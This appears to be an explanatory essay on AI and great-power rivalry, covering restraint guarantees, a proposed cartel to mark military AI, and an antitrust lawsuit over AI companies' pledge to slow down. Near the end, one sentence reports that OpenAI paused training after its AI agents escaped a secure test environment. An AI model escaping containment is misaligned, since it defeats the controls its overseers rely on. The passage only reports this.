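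Intentions can also change. A new president may not feel bound by an old promise, as when Donald Trump abandoned Barack Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. People may also change once they have great power. No government has ever had the kind of dominance that AGI might bring, so rivals have no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival, even if it later wanted to. They discuss measures such as building hardware that keeps AI models from having certain capabilities and writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how models should behave. A guarantee works only if rivals can check it and a later government cannot undo it. Specifications are weak by this standard because the company that wrote them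 can rewrite them. Stronger guarantees may depend on technology that does not exist yet.

In the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, Patell and Guest think credible restraint would take a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. But real adversaries are unlikely to be certain that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would be used against them. In the opening example, F only has to fall from 100 to just under 75. And an adversary that expects to catch up would need the promise to last only until it does.

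Companies might also need to show restraint, because foreign governments may not distinguish them from the state. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program owned by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

### A cartel of states and companies

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look for an agreement that would not depend on trust. They think ordinary arms control would not work for AI, because civilian and military systems look alike and inspectors would have to examine code and data closely enough to learn a country's secrets. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's other weapons.

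Vaynman and Volpe want to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, rather than limit AI in general. They cite long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were still above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Military AI could carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks. States would then find it harder to disguise military work as civilian, and would have less reason to suspect one another.

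The leading states and companies would set these standards as a cartel and deny military AI technology to countries that refused to follow them. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their nuclear exports in much the same way. Companies might join because governments are major customers. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if they were excluded from regulated markets.

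Marking military systems leaves an obvious gap, because an unmarked system could still be military. To catch cheats, inspectors would have to examine unmarked systems, which would bring back the problem of secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also say that a cartel is possible only if the first state to reach AGI would not gain a massive advantage and if nobody could keep a lead secret for long. The cartel would therefore be least likely to work when the temptation to attack was greatest. The Pentagon also wants to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, which would make civilian and military AI harder to separate.

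### Can companies agree to slow down?

Agreements between competitors can also be illegal, and a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making one. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate in slowing AI progress and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

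In a joint statement in July, senior employees of several laboratories had explained why a company might want such an agreement, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, but it loses much less if they slow down too. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, countries face a similar choice when each would be careful only if it could trust the others.

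Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could talk about safety. According to the Associated Press, Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because they may apply to different things. A company can improve its own safeguards without permission, but a joint promise to release models more slowly would directly restrict competition.

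On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that an agreement to slow down is illegal and makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) that they do not object to each company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

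American courts have been hostile to the argument that safety justifies less competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. But the subscribers still have to prove that an agreement exists. Four executives who endorse an idea on the same day may simply share an opinion, and their public support for a slowdown does not show that any company has slowed down.

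Short of granting an exemption, regulators could publish guidance on what competing companies may discuss. American antitrust agencies did this for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break the law.

Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to compare safety tests or warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. It would give less protection to companies that agreed to slow down together, because it only sets out what regulators intend to do, and customers could still sue. An antitrust exemption could stop those lawsuits, but it might also let the largest companies protect their profits in the name of safety. If the government thinks a slowdown is necessary, a public rule seems better than either, since it would also bind companies that had not agreed to slow down.

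### What governments and companies have tried

Early in 2026, Mazarr found that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking about AI the way MAIM predicts. Neither has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's training runs. The American AI industry is large and varied, which already gives it some of the resilience Frelinger and Mueller want, but that resilience comes mostly from competition between companies.

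The US government has made no public commitment of the kind Patell and Guest describe. Nobody has formed the cartel Vaynman and Volpe propose. The closest thing, the voluntary White House Accord, covers American companies and does nothing to mark military AI.

Companies have gone further on their own. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic and Google also cut back their cryptography research that autumn, while the National Security Agency was pressing for tighter control of such work. These steps were narrow or temporary, and none required an agreement among competitors.
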